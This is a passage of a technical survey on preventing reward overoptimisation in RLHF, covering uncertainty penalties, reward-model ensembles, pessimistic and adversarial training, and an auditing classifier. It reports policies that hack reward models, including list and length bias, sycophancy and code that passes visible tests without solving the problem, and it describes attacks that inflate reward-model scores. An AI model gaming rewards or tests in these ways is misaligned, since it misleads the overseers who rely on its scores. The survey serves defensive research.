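$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The quantity to minimise then equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C$. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when $Q=Q^*$, which leaves

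$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Financial mathematicians call this the entropic risk measure. In the example with $\beta=1$, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 65%. The average score falls to −0.298, the KL cost is 0.474, and the total is about 0.18. Other values of $\beta$ give:

| $\beta$ | Weight on the two dissenters | Entropic rule | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
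|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −0.84 | −2.6 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | −0.98 | −31.4 |

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities much, and the result is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. For an ensemble of $k$ members, the entropic score is at least the minimum and at most $\beta\log k$ above it, which is the penalty for moving all the probability onto one member.

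The variance rule comes from expanding the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$. With $\mu$ as the mean, $\sigma^2$ as the variance and $\kappa_3$ as the average cubed deviation from the mean,

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

Stopping after two terms gives the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For a normal distribution the later terms are zero, so the rule is exact. The ten scores are far from normal, and at $\beta=1$ the variance rule subtracts too little because it doesn't account for the outlying scores all being low. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives −2.6, although no reweighting of the ten models could produce an average below −1.

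The variance rule can also lower a response's overall score when one ensemble member raises its own score for that response. If one of the ten models raised its score for the safe response from 0.5 to 3.5, the mean minus half the variance would fall from 0.5 to about 0.40. The score under the entropic rule at $\beta=1$ would rise to 0.60.

The effect on the policy has a simple form when the adversary and the policy's KL penalty share the same $\beta$. Training on ensemble member $i$ alone would multiply a response's reference probability by $\exp(R_i/\beta)$ before rescaling. The mean rule replaces this factor with the geometric mean of all members' factors. The entropic rule uses their harmonic mean, which stays low if even a few factors are low. The minimum rule uses the smallest factor. Barla and colleagues apply the minimum rule to an ensemble of policies.

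Uncertainty alone does not lead to pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an adversary, from a Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training that averages over the possible rewards. This version scores a response at $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is never below its mean reward. At $\beta=1$, uncertainty would raise the suspect response's score to 0.81.

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the policy's KL coefficient for simplicity, though they say the two can differ. This removes a parameter but can make $\lambda$ very large. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, $\lambda$ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5 with that coefficient. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members,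 even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper contains no experiments, so nobody has yet tested the combination on a language model.

### What the estimates cost

Training five reward models of 7 billion parameters each takes five times the compute of training one, and storing them takes about 70 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. During reinforcement learning, all five must score every response. Coste and colleagues consider this relatively efficient, because fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes less compute than pretraining a larger one. But the same memory could hold a single larger reward model, which would itself withstand more optimisation.

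Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory. The members share one frozen network, and each adds its own small correction to the weights. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and columns, member $i$ uses

$$W+B_iA_i,$$

where $B_i$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A_i$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=32$, a correction has about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as $W$. Responses still have to pass through the network once for each member.

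Members that share so much tend to give similar scores. To counter this, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_k$ and train the ensemble to give the stack a high nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) relative to its overall size. The stack has only $r$ independent rows if the members are identical and $kr$ if they are fully distinct. If five members each have orthogonal rows, all of equal length, the relative norm is $\sqrt5$ times as large when the members are also orthogonal to one another as when they are identical.

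The ensemble trains only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But the preference loss uses the members' average score, so individual members need not fit the comparisons. Part of the spread in their scores may therefore come from random initialization and the diversity term, rather than from uncertainty about the reward that the comparisons leave unresolved.

Giving one network several final layers takes less compute, because a single pass produces all the scores. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models built from several experts, cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) considers both ensembles and prompting a language model as sources of the uncertainty estimate.

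A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward model. Developers treat the model's features $e(x,y)$ as fixed and its last-layer weights $\phi$ as uncertain. The weights are approximately normally distributed around their fitted values $\hat\phi$ with covariance matrix $S$, so the reward of a response has mean $\hat\phi^\top e$ and variance $e^\top S e$. Comparisons shrink $S$ in the directions in which the compared responses' features differed. Under this normal approximation, the entropic rule gives exactly $\hat\phi^\top e-e^\top Se/(2\beta)$.

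Quantile models estimate a whole distribution of rewards. To learn the level that a reward $r$ falls below a fraction $\tau$ of the time, training chooses the prediction $q$ that minimises the average of

$$\tau\max(r-q,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-r,0).$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the loss for predicting too high is nine times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount, so minimizing it puts $q$ near the bottom of the distribution. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Dorka that learns such a distribution and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. The ordinary form of the loss needs numerical ratings, which comparisons do not supply. The result also depends heavily on the choice of quantile. If the ten scores were the distribution, the 10% quantile of the suspect response would be −1 and the 25% quantile would be 1, which ignores the dissenting scores. Averaging the lowest 40% of the scores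 is less abrupt and gives 0.

| Estimate | Models in memory | Cost of scoring a response | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | $k$ | $k$ passes | Errors common to all members |
| Adapter ensemble | One, plus $k$ adapters | $k$ passes | The same, and the frozen network's errors |
| Several final layers | One | About one pass | Errors in the shared features |
| Bayesian last layer | One, plus a $d\times d$ matrix | One pass and about $d^2$ multiplications | Errors in the features |
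| Quantile model | One | One pass | Can mistake disagreement among raters for lack of data |

### Tests with and without noisy labels

Coste and colleagues ran the first controlled test of these rules on language models in 2023. They used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 prompts. In half the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels at random because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

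For best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters, every ensemble rule beat the average single model. The final gold score improved by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation with clean or noisy labels, but the mean overoptimised with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the gold score still fell eventually under the minimum and variance rules, though less than with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the fall without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping the fall required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. The KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty therefore worked better together than either alone.

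When PPO maximised the mean, the variance between the members' scores grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the variance rule with noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%, so the penalty mostly kept the policy to responses on which the members agreed. Four members did about as well as five, and both did better than three. A wide range of values of $\lambda$ worked. The improvement persisted with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy.

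Zhai and colleagues found similar effects with adapters. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The policy overoptimised even the mean of their diverse ensemble. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation prevented this in runs with four random seeds, giving lower proxy scores and higher gold scores. However, the baseline in the reinforcement learning comparison was a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so the gain over an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models is unknown.

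Random label reversals are an easy test for ensembles. They make the data less reliable without favouring any kind of answer, so they don't systematically lead the members to overrate the same responses. But human raters can consistently favour long or confident answers, and every member can learn that preference.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues examined this possibility with human comparisons and found that the results depended heavily on how the members differed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

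All 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but their scores differed more on responses selected from many candidates for high reward. When the largest models each chose the best of 64 candidate Reddit summaries, the average reward rose by 2.21 on the model's own scores, 1.96 on the scores of models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 on the scores of models from other runs. Two models from the same run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. Models that share their pretraining therefore share some of their overestimates.

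The table gives the percentage, for the largest ensembles, of answers that a larger reward model rated above those of the starting policy. The summary task used the best of 64 candidates and the assistant task the best of 32.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Assistant, fine-tuning seeds | Assistant, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
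| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Single model | 85.3 | | 77.9 | |

Changing the pretraining seed helped under every rule, and the plain mean did best in every column. Coste and colleagues found instead that the mean failed with noisy labels, but they selected from up to 12,500 candidates. A set of only 64 is less likely to contain a response that a single ensemble member wildly overrates, so pessimism has less to correct.

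Reinforcement learning applies more optimization pressure. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025 cut the evaluator's score from 1.43 to −0.35 when training used a single model. When training used the mean of an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04. With different pretraining seeds, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. These scores may understate reward hacking, because the evaluator learned from the same comparisons as the reward models. A separate judge, PaLM 2, detected more of it.

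Some failures persisted even when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds. Policies trained on the assistant task wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. On a news task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so the penalty for disagreement did not discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data.

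These models are old and small, but the underlying problem does not depend on their size. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and an independent part $u_i$. For $k$ members whose independent errors have the same variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

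Adding members to the ensemble reduces only the independent part of the error. Disagreement, measured as the variance between the members' scores, does not depend on the shared error $c$. If every reward model overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

If all errors have the same variance and any two have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ ensemble members are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even a very large ensemble is equivalent to no more than 2. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, using another learned model as the reference.

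In another experiment, five judges picked from 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using the mean of their scores selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a covariance-weighted average each did so for 13, and the best single judge for 9. The attempts came from a 360-million-parameter model that was right only about 3% of the time, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between the rules. The results agree with the earlier finding that combining models helps more reliably than the choice of rule for combining them.

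Measuring the shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a check of the final answer. If the outside measure is noisy, its errors look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that using two such measures with independent errors removes this distortion. In their mathematics test, however, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful bound on the error, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed.

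### A worst case for the last layer

Instead of training an ensemble, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build a confidence region for the last-layer weights of one reward model. They collect the features of every response in the comparisons in a matrix

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{responses}}e(x,y)\,e(x,y)^\top$$

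and treat all weights $\phi$ with $\sqrt{(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)}\le b$ as plausible. Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the size of the region. The uncertainty of a single response is then

$$U(x,y)=b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)}.$$

The uncertainty estimate is small for a response whose features resemble those in the data. Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ once. With 4,096 features, each estimate then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a pass through a 7-billion-parameter network.

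Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), applies the worst plausible weights to the policy as a whole. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the data. As with the ellipsoidal confidence sets of Zhu and colleagues, the minimum has a closed form:

$$\min_\phi\phi^\top g=\hat\phi^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

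PPO needs a score for each response, and this expression gives only one number for the policy. Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by finding the weights that attain the minimum and scoring every response with them:

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\hat\phi^\top e(x,y)-b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}.$$

The subtracted term is large when a response's features point in the direction the policy has drifted from the reference responses and the data hardly cover that direction. Both $g$ and the worst weights change as the policy changes.

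AdvPO's policy-wide penalty is milder than penalising each response by its own $U$. Suppose that the comparisons contain no information about tone, and that the policy becomes more formal than the reference responses on half the prompts and equally less formal on the other half. Separate penalties would reduce both sets of scores. In AdvPO the two changes cancel in $g$, because no single weight on formality can make both changes lower the reward. In general, the length of an average vector is never more than the average length of the vectors, so the policy-wide penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties measured from the same baseline. However, AdvPO's guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it concerns average reward and so allows poor responses on some prompts if better responses on others offset them.

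Zhang and colleagues justify the region with a theorem about infinitely wide networks, whose error bound includes a constant that the penalty omits. The matrix $M$ can also overstate what the comparisons reveal, because it sums the features of individual responses, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the differences between the two responses in each pair. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about the value of politeness, yet politeness still counts as well covered in $M$. Eisenstein and colleagues add that confidence sets of this kind account for the limited number of comparisons but not for errors in the features learned during pretraining.

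In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter policies and proxies, $U$ rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to use a similar amount of memory, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries. Ordinary PPO overoptimised on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed closer to the starting model and kept a high gold score.

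Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies' answers. They used both GPT-4 and human labellers as judges because GPT-4 alone was biased by the order of the answers. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent of AdvPO | Assistant: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
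|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Separate penalty from $U$ | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Adapter ensemble | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but on summaries much of its lead seems to come from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost 74 to 17 against the full version, and adding them to PPO cut AdvPO's lead over PPO from 57 points to 16. The comparison with separate penalties does not isolate the effect of penalising the whole policy, because only AdvPO had reference responses. Comparing AdvPO without reference responses against separate penalties would have isolated that effect, but the published table does not include that match.

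*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty but replaces $M$ with the covariance of the fine-tuned starting model's features. The penalty is high for responses whose features are unusual for that model, so it has the same weakness as divergence penalties when other models wrote the compared responses.

### Calibration and excessive penalties

A penalty helps only if it is larger where the reward model is more wrong. An early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which responses people should label next, and found no significant improvement. On artificial data with known rewards, larger ensembles gave better estimates, but the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was weak even in the best case. Pessimism can work with somewhat inaccurate uncertainty estimates,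 because it only has to catch the worst overestimates, but if the correlation is weak it will also penalise many good responses.

Hahami and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels. When each pair has a single vote, a response that 51% of people prefer can receive the same label as one that 99% prefer. They suggest recording the degree of preference and training with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability. This should make predicted win rates more accurate on responses like those in the data, but it does not ensure that the uncertainty estimate is right on the unusual responses that a trained policy produces.

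Better win rates also don't show why a prediction is close to one half. If 10,000 people split evenly between two responses, the reward model should predict 50%, with almost no uncertainty that the two rewards are equal. If nobody has compared the responses, 50% may still be the best guess, but the rewards could differ greatly. The penalty should apply only in the second case, and a model that learns a single spread from people's votes can confuse the two.

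Zhai and colleagues reported that a diverse adapter ensemble improved both the accuracy and the calibration of reward models based on Llama 2, but the gain in accuracy is easier to trust. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the ensemble raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.0% and lowered calibration error from 0.515 to 0.485. The calibration error is hard to interpret because its formula groups pairs by the winner's score minus the loser's. The sign of that difference already determines whether the model ranked the pair correctly, so accuracy within most groups is either 0 or 100% by construction.

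The argument for pessimism also shows what happens when a penalty is too large. If $\Gamma$ bounds the error and developers subtract $c\,\Gamma$ with $c\ge1$, the same three lines give

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le(1+c)\,\mathbb E_\pi[\Gamma].$$

Making the penalty five times larger than necessary triples the bound, from 2 to 6 times the comparator's uncertainty. As the penalty coefficient $c$ grows, the policy increasingly picks the responses with the least uncertain rewards, whether or not those responses are good.

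Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too conservative with high-quality answers close to the training data, and Coste and colleagues say the same about the minimum. Developers can't reliably tune the strength of the pessimism on held-out comparisons, because those contain few of the responses that a heavily optimised policy would produce. Experiments with gold models avoid this problem because the gold model scores every new response. With human preferences, choosing $\lambda$ or $b$ well requires new human judgements of the trained policy's answers.

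## Training the reward model against the policy

An uncertainty penalty corrects a reward model's scores after training. Developers can instead train the reward model itself against a policy that seeks high scores. Researchers call this "adversarial" training, but use the word for two different procedures.

In maximin training, the reward model is the adversary. Training lowers its scores for whatever the policy favours, as far as the original comparisons allow, and adds no new data. RPO solves a game of this kind in one step. In attack training, the adversary is a second policy or a search program that looks for responses the reward model overrates. Developers label these responses as bad and train on them, so attack training relies on the new labels being right as well as on the original comparisons.

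### A reward model tuned against best-of-n sampling

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, divide maximin training into three steps. They fit an ordinary reward model, fine-tune it to make it pessimistic, and then optimise a policy on the result. They call the middle step PET, for pessimistic fine-tuning. Its opponent is best-of-$n$ sampling from the supervised model, and $\pi_r^n$ is the resulting policy when $r$ scores the responses. In the notation used for RPO, PET minimises

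$$\eta\,\big(\mathbb E_{\pi_r^n}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)+\ell(r).$$

At each step PET draws $n$ responses to a prompt, picks the one that scores highest, and draws another from the reference policy. The update lowers the score of the picked response, raises the score of the reference response, and improves the fit to a batch of comparisons.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, PET does not need to train a policy alongside the reward model. For any $n$ sampled responses, picking the one with the highest $r$ maximizes reward under $r$, so $\pi_r^n$ is already optimal for $r$ among best-of-$n$ policies. A small change in $r$ therefore affects the policy's value, to first order, only through the scores of the picked responses, so the gradient does not need to account for changes in which responses are picked.

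Xu and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in the class and that all rewards are bounded. They then bound the suboptimality gap against any best-of-$n$ policy with the same $n$ and the same supervised model. Their bound is RPO's without the KL term, but it covers far fewer comparators than RPO's theorem. For example, best-of-64 sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most 64, and its KL divergence from the supervised model is at most $\log 64-63/64$, or about 3.2.

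The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the final reward function is the worst one for the final policy. This follows if the reward class is convex and the policy is the only best response to that reward function, but the theorem requires neither condition.

The A/B/C example shows why a unique best reply matters. A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and C won its only two by luck. With $n=64$ and $\eta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, PET's objective is lowest when A and C both have rewards 0.64 above B's. If C scores higher than A, best-of-64 picks C 47% of the time and PET lowers C's score. If C scores lower, best-of-64 almost never picks it, and its two wins pull its score back up. C's score therefore settles level with A's.

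Like the earlier maximin mixture, the equilibrium policy for this game gives C only 8% of the time, for a true reward of 0.72. But the reward model scores A and C equally, so it does not determine that proportion. A policy that maximises this reward could give A every time, for a true reward of 0.85, or C every time, for −0.85. Even a slight KL penalty would remove this ambiguity, because the policy would then keep A and C in their reference proportions of 49 to 1, and C would get at most 2% of the probability.

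### Removing the KL penalty

Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty rules out good policies that lie far from the reference, and that a pessimistic reward makes the penalty unnecessary. They tested this on TL;DR summaries, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward model. They used Qwen 2.5 32B to compare the summaries with human ones.

| Reward model for PPO | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
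|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that occurred with the ordinary reward model. It also improved best-of-$n$ sampling by 2.6 to 9.8 points at every $n$ from 16 to 128.

The evidence that removing the penalty produces a better policy is weaker. Ordinary PPO with a penalty came within a point of the best result. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred unpenalised PPO with PET to penalised PPO 57% of the time and to DPO 51% of the time. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the first run scored 98.3% against DPO's 95.0%. The average over two random seeds was 96.1%, so the second run scored about 93.9%, below DPO. The settings list only one KL coefficient, so a weaker penalty might have worked better with PET than either option in the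 table.

The theorem does not apply to the unpenalised PPO policy, whose KL divergence of 114 is far larger than best-of-64 sampling can produce. PET directly lowers the scores of only those responses that the supervised model has some chance of producing. PPO can produce other responses, whose scores fall only if the fine-tuning generalises to them. The judge's evaluations suggest that it did here.

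*Correlated Proxies* gives a theoretical case for keeping a penalty. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy and true rewards are correlated for the reference policy's behaviour but the correlation breaks down under optimisation, and proves that regularising towards the reference policy can prevent this. Such a penalty also works against errors that no adversary has found, although a KL penalty is weak when a rare response can have a very large error. Coste and colleagues found that combining a small KL penalty with an uncertainty penalty worked better than either alone, which suggests weakening the KL penalty, but not dropping it, when the reward is pessimistic.

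### A game over uncertain preferences

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, apply maximin training to preferences that no reward function need explain. Let $p(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, and let $\mathcal P$ contain the preference functions that fit the comparisons well enough. The obvious pessimistic objective is

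$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\;p(\pi,\pi').$$

The policy faces the strongest opponent under the least favourable plausible preferences. Gupta and colleagues show how this can go wrong in an example with three responses: a good one, a weak one that always loses to it, and an untested one that has never been compared with either. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the good response half the time and the untested one half the time. If it always gave the good response, the opponent could give the untested one, which would win every time under the worst plausible preferences. The even mixture wins at least 25% of the time against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more.

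Gupta and colleagues therefore allow only opponents that the data cover. In the example, the policy then always gives the good response. In general, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$p^*(\hat\pi,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

for every covered policy $\pi$, where $p^*$ is the true preference function. The number $\varepsilon$ bounds how much plausible preference functions disagree on the data, and $C$ limits how much their squared disagreement can grow for covered policies. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the policy wins at least 37% of comparisons against any covered policy. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Huang and colleagues for general preferences, because the guarantee says nothing about opponents outside the data.

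The practical algorithm, P3O, alternates small updates to the policy and the preference model. The policy is trained to produce responses that beat an opponent, which is a moving average of past policies. The preference model is updated to make the policy lose, with a penalty for departing from its original fit. A variant called PRPO uses a reward model instead of a general preference model. Both algorithms keep a KL penalty on the policy.

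P3O differs from the theory in two ways. First, it maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, so raising the bound may not improve the objective. Second, in the language-model experiments, Gupta and colleagues turned off the term that ties the opponent to the data, because the reference policy and the data were similar. These experiments therefore test pessimism about preferences, but not the restriction that repairs the three-response example. A small simulation did test the restriction, which helped most when the rarely sampled response was poor.

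On TL;DR summaries, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge, P3O beat DPO in 65% of comparisons, REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO) in 63%, and Nash-EMA, a preference-game method without pessimism, in 66%. On an assistant task with 8-billion-parameter models, P3O beat DPO in 69% of comparisons and REINFORCE in 54%, but Nash-EMA in only 33%. PRPO lost narrowly to REINFORCE on the same task. Gupta and colleagues attribute Nash-EMA's lead to the judge's preference for long answers. When they told the judge to favor concision too, both pessimistic methods did much better against Nash-EMA.

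The style of the answers is stronger evidence of reduced exploitation. Nearly all of REINFORCE's assistant answers were lists, as were more than half of Nash-EMA's, while P3O and PRPO used lists at a rate closer to that in the data. The two baselines' answers were also 40 to 50% longer. On summaries, P3O and PRPO moved further from the reference policy than REINFORCE did, yet their summaries stayed about as long as the preferred ones in the data.

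Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not prevent the overuse of lists, because every member rewarded them. Maximin training may do better because it isn't limited to a small sample of the models that fit the data. The adversary can search for a plausible preference function that penalizes lists, even if ordinary training would never produce one.

### Turning attacks into training pairs

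Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to attack a reward model $R_1$, with a second reward model $R_2$ as a check. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the attacking policy a reward of

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

whenever $R_1$ scores the response above the starting model's average for that prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. They set $\lambda$ at around 10. With equal weights on the two models, the attacker tends to find responses that both like to different degrees, and the success rate in one test fell from 93% to 16%.

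Bukharin and colleagues label the attacker's responses without human annotators. They keep those with unusually high disagreement and mark each as the loser against an above-average response from the starting model. To check this rule, they measured the correlation between disagreement and a gold reward, which was only −0.05 for ordinary responses but −0.70 for the attacker's. Human judges also compared 50 pairs for each of three public reward models and agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, so about a fifth of such labels would be doubtful for two of the models.

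Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. With gold rewards, the resulting policy's best score was only slightly higher than usual, but the score hardly fell with further training. With human preference data, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Like all methods based on ensemble disagreement, Adv-RM tends to miss errors that both reward models make, because the attacker gets little reward for finding them.

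Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid the need for a second reward model. Their attacks make small edits to a response or insert an unrelated sentence, looking for changes that raise the score. The label follows from the construction, since such changes should not make a response better. Training adds a penalty of

$$\max\{0,\;r(\text{altered})-r(\text{original})\}^2.$$

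Developers also train the model on small disturbances to its internal representation of each word. This requires no judgement of the altered text, but it covers only the kinds of change they thought to include.

Resistance to one kind of attack often did not carry over to another. Combining the training methods worked best, but many attacks still succeeded. With up to 512 rounds of editing, attacks on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model made a rejected response outscore the preferred one 93 to 99% of the time. Combined training lowered this to 63% and 65% for two kinds of edit, but only to 97% for the third. Inserted sentences had raised the score in 2.3% of cases, and combined training almost eliminated these gains.

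The benefits in later policy training were small. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on the medium-strength robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary one, and lost 42.6%. It also stayed closer to the reference policy. Every run used a KL penalty, and nobody measured the true reward, so these results only suggest less exploitation of the reward model.

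### Auditing responses during policy training

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal features to estimate the probability $A(x,y)$ that a high-scoring response is genuinely good. An attacking policy, the Hacker, maximises the reward plus a multiple of $\log A$, minus a KL penalty. This objective favours high-scoring responses that the Auditor rates as likely to be good.

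The Auditor's positive examples are preferred responses from the comparisons, checked against a measure of success for each task. For the negative examples, Beigi and colleagues score each of the Hacker's responses by multiplying two quantities: how far its reward exceeds that of the preferred response, and how poorly its features align with the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. A response that is excellent in an unfamiliar way could also score high, and training would then treat it as an exploit. On their tasks, this scoring rule did about as well as labels based on the success measures.

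In the second stage, ordinary policy training uses the reward

$$R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma,$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
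| Supervised model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced exploitation most and kept almost all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. The retrained reward model learned from the same attacks, so the Auditor's advantage must come from how it uses them. Beigi and colleagues say that retraining a reward model is a one-time repair, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor during policy training too, so a policy could also learn to evade it. The Auditor's use of internal features may matter more, since these features differed between good responses and exploits even when their rewards were nearly identical.

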